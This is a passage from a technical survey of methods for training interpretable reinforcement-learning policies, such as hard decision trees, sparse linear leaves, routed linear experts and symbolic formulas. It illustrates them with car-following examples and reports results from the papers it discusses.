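ICCT chooses the branch the same way, applying the same function to the pair $(u,0)$. The softmax of this pair is $(\sigma(u),1-\sigma(u))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, or about $(0.95,0.05)$ in the example. The forward pass rounds this to $(1,0)$, and the backward pass uses the sigmoid's slope, $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))\approx0.045$.

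Paleja and colleagues use the plain softmax. Dividing the weights by a small temperature first would bring the softmax closer to the hard choice and so reduce the mismatch between the two passes, but they warn that the gradients then vary too much for stable training. The steep sigmoid has the same trade-off.

A hard version of the four-leaf car tree shows what the gradient does to a threshold. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the root (gap above 25 metres) sends the state left, and the car accelerates at $+1$. Had the root sent it right, the car would have braked at $-3$. The root's sigmoid has the value 0.62, as before, so the straight-through derivative of the mean with respect to the threshold is

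$$-0.1\times0.62\times0.38\times\big(1-(-3)\big)\approx-0.094.$$

In the soft tree the figure was $-0.075$. If braking would have gone better, training raises the threshold. The hard path for this state never reaches node 3, which handles short gaps, so node 3's contribution to the output is multiplied by exactly zero and it gets no gradient. In the soft tree that factor was 0.38. Each state therefore trains only the tests on its own path and the leaf at the end.

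### Why the gradient is biased

According to that derivative, raising the threshold by five metres would lower the acceleration by 0.47. The acceleration actually stays at $+1$ until the threshold reaches 30 metres, then drops by 4. The derivative has the right sign here, but its size means little.

Training with the straight-through derivative can even move a weight in the wrong direction. In the earlier node with weights $(2,1)$, the derivative for $w_2$ is negative, so if a higher input would have been better, training lowers $w_2$ and moves the node further from switching features. But if $w_2$ rose just past 2, the node would test the second feature, and its input would rise from 3 to about $2\times3-1=5$. The derivative misses this because it compares the features' contributions at the current weights, while the switch only happens at a larger $w_2$. Had $w_2$ started at 1.5, the derivative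 would have been about $+0.12$, and training would have raised $w_2$ towards the switch.

A real update averages over many states, which cancels some of these errors. Others remain however much data the car collects, which makes the gradient estimate biased. The basic policy gradient is noisy, but for a smooth policy its average is the true slope of the expected return. The straight-through gradient, even when averaged, is generally not the slope of any function. The guarantee of reaching a local optimum therefore doesn't carry over to these trees, and the evidence that they work comes from experiments.

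The most direct experiment compares an ICCT with a soft tree that Paleja and colleagues hardened after training. Both trees have the same number of leaves, with a full linear formula in each, and both were trained with SAC on five random seeds. The ICCT scored 1000 on Inverted Pendulum against 84 for the hardened tree, 300.5 against $-126.6$ on Lunar Lander, and 476.6 against $-39,826$ on Lane Keeping. Since the finished trees have the same form, the difference has to come from training. With constant leaves, the ICCT scored 984 on Inverted Pendulum against 5 for the hardened tree, but that comparison is less even because the ICCT had 32 leaves and the hardened tree had two.

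### Adding noise to the choice of feature

The best-known alternative for such choices is the Gumbel-Softmax. It adds a random number to each weight before applying the softmax, so a feature with a smaller weight sometimes ends up with the largest value. With weights of 2 and 1, this happens 27% of the time. The noise could help by letting the tree try other features. Paleja and colleagues replaced their softmax with this version and trained both with the same settings.

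| Leaves | Task | ICCT | With Gumbel noise | With noise, then hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Lunar Lander | 190.1 | 113.2 | −20.1 |
| | Lane Keeping | 437.6 | −853.4 | −658.1 |
| Two features | Lunar Lander | 258.4 | 161.7 | 62.3 |
| | Lane Keeping | 458.5 | −560.6 | −945.0 |
| All features | Lunar Lander | 300.5 | 276.7 | 239.0 |
| | Lane Keeping | 476.6 | 412.6 | 309.1 |

On Lunar Lander, a score above 200 counts as a successful landing. With two features per leaf, ICCT scored above 200, but the noisy version did not, even before hardening. The noise also brings back the conversion loss that ICCT was meant to remove, because a node's choice of feature varies from step to step during training and the hardened tree contains only one of those choices.

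The noisy version scored lower in all six comparisons, but the drop was much smaller when every leaf could use all the features. ICCT uses the same selection function to pick features for the leaves, so in the sparse versions the noise affects the leaves as well as the nodes. Some of these averages are very uncertain. The score of 62.3, for example, has a standard error of 82.2. All versions also used the same settings, and the noisy ones might have done better with their own.

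### SYMPOL's two matrices

Marton and colleagues designed SYMPOL for PPO and for trees with constant leaves. SYMPOL also selects features and branches with straight-through gradients, but it stores the tree differently. For a tree of depth $d$ and a state with $m$ features, it keeps two matrices, $I$ and $T$, each with $2^d-1$ rows (one per node) and $m$ columns (one per feature). For each feature at each node, $I$ contains a score and $T$ contains a threshold.

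Suppose the row of $I$ for the car's root has a score of 0.4 for speed and 0.9 for gap, and the row of $T$ has thresholds of 18 metres per second and 25 metres. An operation called hardmax turns the scores into the vector $\iota=(0,1)$, which selects the gap. The node then computes

$$S=\mathrm{round}\big(\sigma(\iota^{\top}s-\iota^{\top}\tau)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the row of thresholds. With a gap of 30 metres, the sigmoid gives $\sigma(30-25)=0.993$, which rounds to 1. Both hardmax and rounding have zero derivatives, so SYMPOL replaces them with smooth substitutes in the backward pass.

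For each leaf, the tree multiplies the results along the path to it, using $S$ for one branch and $1-S$ for the other. The product is 1 for one leaf and 0 for the others, so the sum of the leaf actions weighted by these products is that one leaf's action. The formula has the same form as a soft tree's, except that every factor is 0 or 1. A computer can evaluate it with ordinary matrix operations, which makes training fast. On the four tasks that the simulator could run in parallel, a million time steps took an average of 29 seconds with SYMPOL and 24 seconds with an MLP.

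The extra thresholds are useful when a node changes its feature. If the score for speed overtakes the score for gap, the root starts to test speed against 18 metres per second, the threshold it stores for speed. An ICCT node has only one $b$ for all features. After a switch, its threshold is $b$ divided by the new feature's weight, an arbitrary value that further training has to correct.

If the gap proves useful early on, its score may still grow so large that no other feature's score can overtake it in the remaining training. SYMPOL therefore applies weight decay, which shrinks the scores slightly at every update and keeps them close enough together for their order to change. It also applies weight decay to the values in the leaves, but not to the thresholds, because a threshold of 25 metres is no more extreme than one of 5 metres.

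SYMPOL also uses separate learning rates for thresholds, feature scores and leaf values. On four of the five control tasks, automatic tuning set the rate for feature scores to roughly ten or more times the rate for thresholds.

### What happens when the root changes

While a small update to a neural network usually changes its actions a little, an update of the same size to a hard tree may leave the policy unchanged or change most of it. Marton and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in training hard trees, and it is worst near the root, because every state passes through there.

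When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of only 5 metres, the root sends this state to the node for short gaps, and the car brakes at $-3$. Suppose one update changes the root's scores enough that the root instead tests whether speed is above 18 metres per second. The same state now goes left, to a node that training has only used for long gaps. The speed is below that node's threshold of 25, so the car accelerates at $+1$ towards the vehicle in front, even though none of the lower nodes or leaves has changed.

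PPO's clipping offers little protection here, because it relies on gradual changes and this one happens all at once. With a spread of 0.5, the mean has moved by eight standard deviations, so the policy now has almost no chance of choosing the old braking action.

The problem also compounds, because the training data come from the policy's own driving. A new root changes which states the car visits, so the next update has to work with different data. SYMPOL uses two measures to counter this, and both make updates more cautious as training goes on.

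SYMPOL starts with short rollouts, the stretches of experience that PPO collects before each round of updates, and doubles their length in stages until they are 128 times as long. Early in training, a pendulum flips over repeatedly, and a small sample is enough to learn from. A better policy produces longer and more varied episodes, which a short rollout would not cover. SYMPOL also increases the batch size, the number of samples used for each gradient step, at the same rate. Small batches give noisy gradients, which help the tree try different splits early in training. Later, large batches make it less likely that a few unusual samples will change a split near the root.

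Marton and colleagues removed the components one at a time and averaged each result over 25 test episodes from five training runs. The last column rescales the scores so that 1 is the best version's score on each task and 0 is close to the worst.

| Version | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar | Pendulum | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SYMPOL | 500 | −79.9 | −57.4 | 94.3 | −323.3 | 0.988 |
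| No weight decay | 416.1 | −78.3 | −97.3 | 0.0 | −393.5 | 0.865 |
| Fixed rollout length | 456.1 | −92.0 | −178.2 | −144.1 | −434.4 | 0.598 |
| Fixed batch size | 498.8 | −81.7 | −320.7 | −1818.8 | −434.4 | 0.372 |
| Same architecture for actor and critic | 135.6 | −196.4 | −276.8 | −552.4 | −1219.4 | 0.080 |

The largest loss came from giving the critic the same architecture as the actor, presumably also a tree. This supports the point that a readable actor can depend on an unreadable critic. A tree with constant leaves can predict only a limited number of different returns, and poor predictions lead to poor advantage estimates.

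The stability measures mattered most on LunarLander and MountainCar and hardly at all on Acrobot. Weight decay had the smallest effect on average, and Acrobot even went slightly better without it. On MountainCar, however, removing it led to a score of zero, which is what a car gets if it never uses its engine. (The table gives the same Pendulum score for two different versions, which may be a copying error.)

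Even the full method is not always stable. Training on MountainCar fluctuated widely at first, which Marton and colleagues attribute to the task's rare rewards and to the short rollouts and small batches at that stage. They also replaced PPO with A2C, an older and less stable algorithm. SYMPOL still scored 500 on CartPole, but its score fell from $-323$ to $-502$ on Pendulum and from 94 to 58 on MountainCar.

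### The size of the finished trees

Marton and colleagues trained every SYMPOL tree at depth 7, which allows for 127 tests and 128 leaves, or 255 nodes in all. Many of these nodes are unnecessary. A test is redundant if its threshold lies outside the feature's range, such as a threshold below zero for a gap. It is also redundant if a test higher up has already settled the answer. For example, a gap known to exceed 25 metres must also exceed 10. Removing redundant tests does not change the policy's actions.

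After this pruning, the trees had 50.5 nodes on average, about half of them tests and half leaves. Average sizes ranged from 23.4 nodes on MountainCar to 78.6 on Acrobot. Trees that Marton and colleagues distilled from a neural network had 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. Hardened soft trees were much smaller, at 16.5 nodes, but performed badly.

Whether 50 nodes are few enough to read depends on the tree. The main rule in one of the MountainCar trees is simply to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, and the rest of the tree mostly adjusts how hard. A CartPole tree with 59 nodes is harder to read. Its upper levels test the pole's angle and angular velocity, as expected, but many of the lower tests use the cart's position, which a policy doesn't need in order to solve this task. SYMPOL's objective doesn't reward smaller trees, so such tests can remain even if they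 don't improve the score.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a doctoral thesis, develops SYMPOL's matrix representation and straight-through gradient into a general way to train hard trees, with uses in classifying tabular data and in models that combine several types of data. It also extends the method to ensembles, which combine many trees and weight them differently for each input. This gives up some readability for performance. For policies, Marton and colleagues had already ruled out ensembles with hundreds of trees as impossible to interpret.

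### Refitting the tree in every round

Neither ICCT nor SYMPOL removes the bias, because both still differentiate through the tree. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduces Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), which instead differentiates only with respect to the tree's outputs. DTPO uses the policy gradient to determine what the tree should have output in each state, and an ordinary tree-fitting routine then builds a new tree that matches those outputs as closely as it can.

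DTPO works with discrete actions, and each leaf stores a probability for every action. It begins with a single leaf that makes all actions equally likely. In each round it does the following:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 time steps and estimate the advantage of every action taken.
2. For each time step, take the logarithms of the action probabilities, $l_t$, and move them along the gradient to get a target $Y_t=\mathrm{softmax}(l_t+\eta\nabla L(l_t))$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $L$ is PPO's objective without the clipping.
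3. Fit a regression tree that predicts $Y_t$ from the state $s_t$.
4. Keep the new tree only if it improves the objective.
5. Update the critic, which is a neural network, as in PPO.

Suppose the car can only brake or coast, each with probability 0.5. It brakes at a gap of 10 metres, with an advantage of $+1$. A gradient step on this one time step, with $\eta=1$, raises the logit for braking by 0.5 and lowers the logit for coasting by 0.5, so the target probability of braking is 0.73. At another time step, the car brakes at a gap of 60 metres with an advantage of $-1$, and the target is 0.27. After 10,000 steps there are many such targets, with high ones mostly at short gaps and low ones mostly at long gaps.

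The fitting routine tries possible splits on every feature and takes the one that leaves the smallest squared error. It then repeats this on each side of the split. In the example it would find a threshold on the gap between 10 and 60 metres. The routine doesn't use the derivative of a threshold, and it compares speed and gap directly as candidates for the root.

Gradient boosting, a standard method in supervised learning, similarly fits trees to gradient-based targets, but it adds each new tree to the previous ones. DTPO discards the old tree, so the policy remains a single tree and even its root can change in every round. Vos and Verwer contrast this with older methods for growing a hard tree during training, such as one that Gupta, Talvitie and Bowling published in 2015. Those methods add splits one by one and can't undo a bad split.

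Fitting a new tree each round requires a lot of data, because the tree is fitted only to the current batch, whereas a neural network's parameters retain what it learned from earlier ones. If the last 10,000 steps contain no emergency stops, the new tree may have no rule for them. Vos and Verwer found that 10,000 steps per round worked well in most tasks, and they recommend up to 50,000 for complex ones. At 10,000 steps per round, 1,500 rounds take about 15 million steps, compared with one million for SYMPOL. Refitting also doesn't guarantee progress, since a greedy routine with a limited number of leaves may not match the targets well, so DTPO checks every new tree before accepting it.

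DTPO's tests are hard throughout training, but its leaves hold action probabilities, so it also needs a small conversion to a finished policy that always takes the most probable action. To limit the drop in performance from this conversion, the algorithm makes a deterministic copy of the tree every ten rounds, scores it on separate episodes, and returns the best copy at the end.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER, which copies a neural network into a tree. With trees of at most 16 leaves and scores averaged over three random seeds, DTPO scored higher in seven of 17 tasks and VIPER in ten. VIPER often scored higher when its neural network had found a good policy, but on tic-tac-toe the network scored 0.98 while VIPER's tree scored 0.67 and DTPO's scored 0.86. In a three-dimensional maze, the network failed completely, and VIPER scored 0 while DTPO scored 49.3.

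The DTPO paper also reports how small a tree can be and still work. On CartPole, a tree with four leaves (seven nodes in total) was enough for a nearly perfect score, while SYMPOL's trees averaged 39.4 nodes after pruning. The comparison somewhat favors DTPO, because the four-leaf tree is the best of six runs and each run used 25 million steps. But it suggests that much of a SYMPOL tree is there because a depth of 7 allows it. Swinging the pole up from a hanging position took at least 64 leaves, so some tasks need large trees if each leaf holds a fixed action.

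The main limitation for robots is that all 17 tasks have discrete actions. The pendulum normally takes any torque within a range, but here it could take only full torque in one direction or the other, and DTPO scored $-628$ on it, compared with $-207$ for VIPER. Vos and Verwer expect the method to extend to continuous actions fairly easily. A leaf would then store a mean action instead of probabilities, and the gradient would supply a target for that mean.

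### Searching for the best tree

DTPO picks its splits greedily, so it can miss a split that only helps in combination with another one further down. SPOT, the integer-programming method of Xiong and colleagues, searches over whole trees instead. It starts from a random policy and computes the value of every state under that policy. It then searches for the tree that chooses the best actions given those values, with more weight on states that the policy visits often. That tree becomes the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

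SPOT finds that tree with branch and bound. The algorithm divides the possible features, thresholds and leaf actions into groups and calculates the best score that any tree in a group could reach. If this is lower than the score of a tree it already has, it discards the group without examining the trees in it. The search therefore ends with a tree that is provably the best for the current values. No gradient method offers this guarantee, but it covers only one round at a time. The values come from the previous tree, so the final tree may not be the best overall.

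An earlier method, also by Vos and Verwer, formulates the whole problem as a single integer program. Xiong and colleagues report that it handles roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and took hours to outperform VIPER on tic-tac-toe. SPOT is about ten times as fast because it needs to branch only on the variables that describe the tree, not on those that assign each state to a leaf.

Both methods need a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. For the car, rounding speed and gap to 100 levels each would give a list of 10,000 states. Lunar Lander has eight state variables, two of which only record whether a leg touches the ground. Rounding the other six to ten levels each would give four million states, and an engineer would still have to work out the transition probabilities for each one.

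## What the leaves compute: constants, sparse linear rules and learned skills

DTPO and SPOT choose among a few fixed actions, so one constant per leaf is enough. A motor accepts any torque within its range, and a tree with constant leaves can only approximate a smooth response in steps. Suppose the right force for balancing a pole is $a=-2x$, where the tilt $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1. If each constant must be within 0.05 of the right force, one leaf can cover forces in a band 0.1 wide, which corresponds to a tilt interval 0.05 wide. The full tilt range is 2 wide, so the tree needs 40 leaves, whereas a single leaf containing the rule $-2x$ gives the exact force everywhere.

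The Inverted Pendulum results of Paleja and colleagues follow this pattern. ICCT scored 984 with 32 constant leaves. It reached 1000 with eight leaves that each used one of the four features, with four leaves that each used two, and with two leaves that each used three or all four. The policy also shrank, from 125 parameters with constant leaves to 13 with two linear leaves that each used all four features.

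### Sparse linear rules

A linear rule with four terms is easy to read, but many tasks have more features. In the Figure-8 driving task, the policy receives the position and speed of 14 cars, so a full rule would have 28 coefficients in every leaf. ICCT therefore limits each leaf to $e$ features, a number that the designer sets in advance. For a state with $m$ features, the leaf's mean action is

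$$\mu(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_j(\kappa_js_j+\phi_j),\qquad u=\mathrm{top}_e\big(\mathrm{softmax}(|\omega|)\big).$$

Each feature has a slope $\kappa_j$, an offset $\phi_j$ and a selection score $\omega_j$. The selector $\mathrm{top}_e$ sets $u_j$ to 1 for the $e$ features whose scores are largest in absolute value and to 0 for the rest. (Paleja and colleagues put a minus sign before the offsets in one formula and a plus sign in another. This makes no difference, because training can give an offset either sign.)

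ICCT selects the top $e$ features for a leaf by repeating the straight-through selection it uses at its nodes $e$ times. With scores of 0.3, $-1.2$ and 0.8, the softmax of the absolute values is about $(0.20,0.48,0.32)$, so a leaf with $e=2$ keeps the second and third features. If the policy controls several motors, each leaf has a separate rule for each motor.

A leaf uses a score to select a feature and a separate slope to scale it, whereas a node uses the same weight for both. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would change the slope the leaf needs, but not the score for speed.

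A more common way to shorten a formula is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum_j|\kappa_j|$ to the training loss. Paleja and colleagues also tried this and point out that it leaves weights near zero instead of exactly zero. The slope of the penalty is $\lambda$ for any positive weight and $-\lambda$ for any negative one, however small the weight is. If each update moves a weight by 0.001, a weight of 0.0004 goes to $-0.0006$, then back to 0.0004, and so on. Noise in the reward gradient also keeps the weights moving. A Lunar Lander leaf would therefore still have eight terms per engine, and deleting the small ones after training would bring back a conversion step. (Statistical software can produce exact zeros with an L1 penalty, but it uses an extra step that sets small weights to zero.)

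### How many features a leaf needs

The table gives ICCT's average score over five training runs for each type of leaf. The trees have 16 leaves on the four driving tasks. On Lunar Lander they have 32 constant leaves or eight linear ones.

| Task | Constant | One feature | Two features | Three features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 984.0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
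| Lunar Lander | 192.4 | 190.1 | 258.4 | 275.8 | 300.5 |
| Lane Keeping | 374.2 | 437.6 | 458.5 | 448.8 | 476.6 |
| Single-Lane Ring | 120.5 | 121.6 | 121.9 | 120.8 | 120.7 |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1271.7 | 1269.6 | 1280.4 | 1280.8 | 1248.6 |
| Figure-8 | 1003.8 | 1072.4 | 1088.6 | 1048.7 | 994.1 |

On Lunar Lander, every feature added to each leaf's formula raised the score. The second feature made the largest difference and took the average past the 200 needed for a successful landing. When Paleja and colleagues kept two features per leaf and increased the number of leaves from 2 to 32, the score improved only slightly. On this task, adding features to the leaves is therefore a better use of complexity than adding tests.

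The result was similar in a simulation of the I-94 highway in Michigan, where the policy has 19 inputs and controls both acceleration and steering. With four leaves, allowing each leaf a second feature raised the return from 858.7 to 910.9 and reduced unsafe lane changes in ten test episodes from 30 to none. Using eight leaves with one feature each raised the return only to 871.8 and left nine unsafe lane changes.

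More features do not always help, though. The type of leaf made almost no difference on the Single-Lane Ring, and on Figure-8 the full 28-coefficient rule scored lower than a two-coefficient rule. Perhaps the extra coefficients were harder to learn from the same amount of driving. A designer can't know the right number of features in advance, but these results suggest starting with two.

### One path through the Lunar Lander tree

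Paleja and colleagues published a Lunar Lander tree with eight leaves and one feature in each formula. The tree uses its leftmost leaf when the left leg is not touching the ground, the horizontal velocity is above $-0.07$ metres per second, and the angular velocity is above zero. That leaf sets the main engine's command to 2.1 times the tilt angle plus 0.2, and the side engines' command to 9.8 times the tilt angle minus 0.5.

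At a tilt of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, this gives 0.41 for the main engine and 0.48 for the side engines. When the lander is upright, the commands are 0.2 and $-0.5$. The side command changes sign at a tilt of about three degrees, which is the neutral position on this path. This tilt may help to slow a sideways drift, since the path excludes all but very slow movement in the negative direction. An engineer can change the neutral angle by editing the 0.5 by hand, but that would change the lander's behaviour in every state that reaches this leaf.

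This is also the least successful type of linear leaf on Lunar Lander. With two features, each command would have a second term, and the reader would have to consider how the two terms interact.

### Can a tree represent any policy?

Paleja and colleagues also claim that ICCTs are universal function approximators. For any continuous policy on a bounded range of states, there should be an ICCT that comes as close to it as desired. Their proof starts from the output of a four-leaf tree with constant leaves, which is the same sum of products as in a soft tree but with every $y_i$ equal to 0 or 1. They write that it simplifies directly to

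$$G(s)=\sum_jp_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}s+b_j),$$

the form for which Cybenko proved universal approximation in 1989.

This step doesn't work as written. If $\sigma$ is a hard step and there are two features, each term of $G$ jumps across a whole straight line, and so does any finite sum of such terms. The product $y_1y_2$, which can stand for "the gap is above 25 metres and the speed is above 25 metres per second", equals 1 in one quarter of the plane. The edge of that region has a corner, so no such sum can equal the product. Even if the step did work, it would show that every tree is one of Cybenko's sums, but the theorem requires trees to be able to imitate those sums.

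The claim itself is true and has a simpler proof. For any error $\varepsilon > 0$, a continuous policy on a closed, bounded region changes by at most $\varepsilon$ between two states that are close enough together. A tree can use single-feature tests to divide each feature's range into $n$ equal intervals, which splits the region into boxes. If $n is large enough, any two states in the same box are that close. If each leaf then stores the policy's action at the centre of its box, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Linear leaves can do the same with slopes of zero.

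This grid has $n^d$ boxes for $d$ features, and some policies need that many constant leaves. Suppose the right action is $-2$ times the average of $d$ features, each between $-1$ and 1, and the tree must again stay within 0.05 of it. Each leaf covers a box in which the right action can vary by at most 0.1, so the box's sides can average at most 0.05. For a given average, a box has the largest volume when all its sides are equal, so its volume is at most $0.05^d$. The whole region has volume $2^d$, so the tree needs at least $(2/0.05)^d=40^d$ leaves.

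That makes 1,600 leaves for two features, about 2.6 million for the four features of Inverted Pendulum, and 6.6 trillion for the eight of Lunar Lander. A single linear leaf would again be exact. Paleja and colleagues conclude that ICCTs can learn policies in any domain if the tree has a reasonable depth. But the required depth grows only in proportion to $d$, so it can look reasonable even when the tree has far too many leaves to store or read.

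### Linear experts with a linear router

Linear leaves help most when one rule works over a large region, but that region need not be a box. Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *SMOSE*, replace the tree with a router that chooses among eight linear rules, called experts:

$$\mu(s)=K_ms,\qquad m=\arg\max_i\,(\Gamma s)_i.$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ gives each expert a score that is linear in the state. The expert with the highest score, $m$, controls the robot alone for that time step, using its own coefficient matrix $K_m$. SMOSE trains the router and the experts together with SAC and a neural critic. It applies a softmax to the scores before picking the highest, so the gradient reaches the router weights of all eight experts.

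The router could still rely on one or two experts, so the others never learn anything useful. To prevent this, SMOSE adds two penalties for dividing the work unevenly. Each is half the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the experts' shares to their mean, so it is zero when all shares are equal.

Vincze and colleagues tested SMOSE on six simulated robots, with ten training runs and 100 test episodes per run, and compared it with earlier readable policies. One of these, Metric-40, comes from *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020). It blends 40 experts, weighting each by how strongly the current state belongs to its cluster. Two others, CGP and LGP, are forms of genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of training them by gradient.

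| Task | SMOSE | Metric-40 | CGP | LGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4224 | 775 | 1090 | 1080 |
| Hopper | 2816 | 2005 | 1150 | 1120 |
| Ant | 3245 | 2211 | 1130 | 1210 |
| HalfCheetah | 7310 | 2211 | 6375 | 6389 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | – | −68.5 | −58.5 |
| Swimmer | 45.4 | – | 280 | 278.5 |

SMOSE scored highest on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, Swimmer, it scored less than a fifth of what the evolved programs did. Its linear experts may not be the main reason, since neural policies trained with SAC also scored only 59 to 72 on that task. The baseline scores are approximate, because Vincze and colleagues read them off plots in earlier papers. They also list identical Metric-40 scores and spreads for Ant and HalfCheetah, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

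Vincze and colleagues printed the whole policy for Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Suppose the target is at $x=0.1$ and $y=0.1$, and the fingertip is 0.05 directly below it. Expert 4 has the highest score, 0.71, so it sets the first joint's torque to $-3.9$ times the target's $x$-coordinate, or $-0.39$. Expert 3, with a score of 0.68, would have set that torque to $+0.29$. A small movement of the arm can therefore reverse the torque. The printed formulas also seem to leave out small weights, which could change which expert is selected when the scores are this close.

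It's harder to say what the experts are for. Vincze and colleagues suggest that expert 3 moves away from the target to build momentum for the experts that follow. That is a guess about the arm's physics and doesn't follow from the coefficients, because the effect of a torque on the fingertip depends on the angles of both joints. Two of the coefficients for expert 2's second torque also have opposite signs in the paper's formula and its chart of the weights, and the interpretation follows the formula.

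SMOSE's policy has no hidden layers, but its size makes it hard to read. The Walker2d policy has 1,872 parameters, 360 of them active in each decision. The router causes most of the difficulty, because the boundary between two experts depends on a weighted sum of all the features. To make the router easier to read, Vincze and colleagues fit one shallow decision tree per expert to its recorded choices. The robot still uses the original router, so these trees are a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong near the boundaries.

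### Linear rules with a neural selector

Neural policies are often piecewise linear as well. An MLP with ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the states into regions and applies one linear rule in each. The large number of regions makes the policy hard to interpret. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, found that a SAC policy for a running robot called Cheetah used about 950 different rules in an episode of 1,000 steps.

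Making the network smaller reduced the number of rules, but also the return. The small networks needed at least 200 rules per episode to reach a return of 700, whereas large networks reached 800. An L1 penalty on the network's weights did not help either. With a strength of $10^{-5}$, a large network still used 917 rules. At ten times that strength, the network used a single rule and its return was 0.8.

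Wabartha and Pineau's own design, the HyperCombinator, sets the number of rules directly. A neural network reads the state and selects one of 8 or 64 linear rules, and a final function squashes the rule's output into the allowed range of actions. The selection uses the Gumbel-Softmax with a straight-through gradient. Gumbel noise had hurt ICCT, but the HyperCombinator adds it only when computing the actor's updates. When the robot acts, it always uses the most probable rule, so the policy needs no conversion after training. As in SMOSE, the selector can end up using a single rule, so an entropy bonus encourages it to use all of them.

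The HyperCombinator scored 0.81 with 8 rules and 0.85 with 64, compared with 0.87 for SAC's neural policy. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results from 23 tasks. Four rules were enough for a return above 900 on a walking task. The return rose up to 128 rules and fell at 256, possibly because so many rules are hard to coordinate. The policy's actions can change abruptly when it switches rules, but this didn't seem to make it fragile. After 100 random actions in the middle of a run, the Cheetah lost no more reward with the HyperCombinator than with SAC.

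Both the rules and the order in which the policy uses them can be informative. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, one rule has a negative coefficient on the cart's velocity, so it pushes the cart left when the cart moves right, which steadies the pole. In a maze, a four-legged robot with eight rules alternated between two of them to walk straight and between two others to turn. Wabartha and Pineau matched these patterns to the robot's movements, partly by watching a video.

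The selector remains opaque, as Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge. In their control experiments it has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, one more layer than the neural policy it replaces. A feature can influence the action even when its coefficient in the active rule is zero, because the selector may have used that feature to choose the rule. If a HyperCombinator drove the car from the earlier examples, speed could be absent from every rule and still determine when the car brakes.

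An earlier paper, *Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, had combined a small number of linear policies to match deep reinforcement learning on several benchmarks, but it blended them with soft weights. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) makes the selection readable. It places points among the states and applies the linear rule of the point nearest the current state. For a simple navigation task with two coordinates, it lists a dozen points and their rules, so a reader could easily find the right rule on a map. That would be much harder with 20 features, and the nearest point would also depend on how the features are scaled.

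### A tree that selects learned skills

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkillTree*, keep the selection readable and let a learned model produce the movements. Their tasks involve robot arms that have to complete several steps in order, such as opening a microwave, moving a kettle, turning on a burner and switching on a light. An episode lasts 280 to 360 time steps, and the reward is sparse. They train the policy in three stages:

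1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learns from recorded demonstrations. It assigns every stretch of ten time steps to one of 16 codes (8 in one environment), which serve as skills. Its decoder learns to turn a skill and the current state into an action.
2. A soft decision tree learns to select a skill every ten steps, using a version of SAC that discourages choices unlike those in the demonstrations. The decoder stays fixed.
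3. A standard tree-fitting routine fits a hard tree with 64 leaves to the soft tree's recorded choices.

The table shows the average number of completed subtasks. The Kitchen tasks and CALVIN each have four subtasks. In Office, the arm puts objects into containers. SPiRL is a neural method that also selects skills. The ordinary trees imitate SPiRL and have 949 to 998 leaves.

| Policy | Kitchen, first task | Kitchen, second task | CALVIN | Office |
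|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary tree | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| SkillTree, soft | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree, hard | 3.06 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree, hard, filtered data | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

SkillTree lost almost nothing when it became hard, unlike the hardened trees of Silva and colleagues. One reason is that Wen and colleagues fitted a new tree to the soft tree's choices instead of deleting weights from the soft tree. Another is that the tree only picks a skill, and the decoder can still adjust the arm's movement at every step. The filtered version learned only from episodes in which the soft tree had completed at least two subtasks (one in Office), which probably explains how it could outperform the soft tree.

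Much smaller trees can work too. On the first Kitchen task, a tree of depth three completed 3.03 subtasks on average. Half of the 60 available inputs were fixed task parameters, which carry no information about the current state. All the tree's tests use inputs from the other half, which give the positions of the arm and the objects.

The skills are identified only by number, so Wen and colleagues ran each one on its own and recorded which subtasks it completed. A label such as "moves the kettle" summarises those test runs and doesn't guarantee what the skill will do from another starting position. The method also needs demonstrations, and Wen and colleagues say the tree is poorly suited to camera images.

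The decoder is the opaque part, and it produces every command the arm receives. A reader can trace why the arm started a skill, but the tree makes no further choice for the next ten steps. If the arm knocks over the kettle during those steps, an engineer may have to look for the cause in the decoder's weights.

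## Policies written as formulas

A symbolic policy computes each action with a single formula. The formula can contain products, quotients and functions such as sine or logarithm, whereas a linear leaf can only compute a weighted sum of its features. The same formula covers every state, so the policy needs no tree or router. Gradient training can tune the constants in a formula, but it can't directly choose the operators, because no small change turns a plus sign into a multiplication sign.

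### Generating formulas symbol by symbol

Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, get around this by never differentiating the formula. Their method, deep symbolic policy (DSP), trains a recurrent neural network, which generates a sequence one item at a time and bases each item on the earlier ones. The items are operators, state variables and constants. The car's rule $a=k(g-2v)$ becomes the sequence

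$$\times,\quad k,\quad -,\quad g,\quad \times,\quad 2,\quad v,$$

in which each operator comes before the things it applies to. This order makes brackets unnecessary. It describes an expression tree, with the first multiplication at the root and the variables and constants at the ends of the branches. (Unlike a decision tree, an expression tree contains no tests.)

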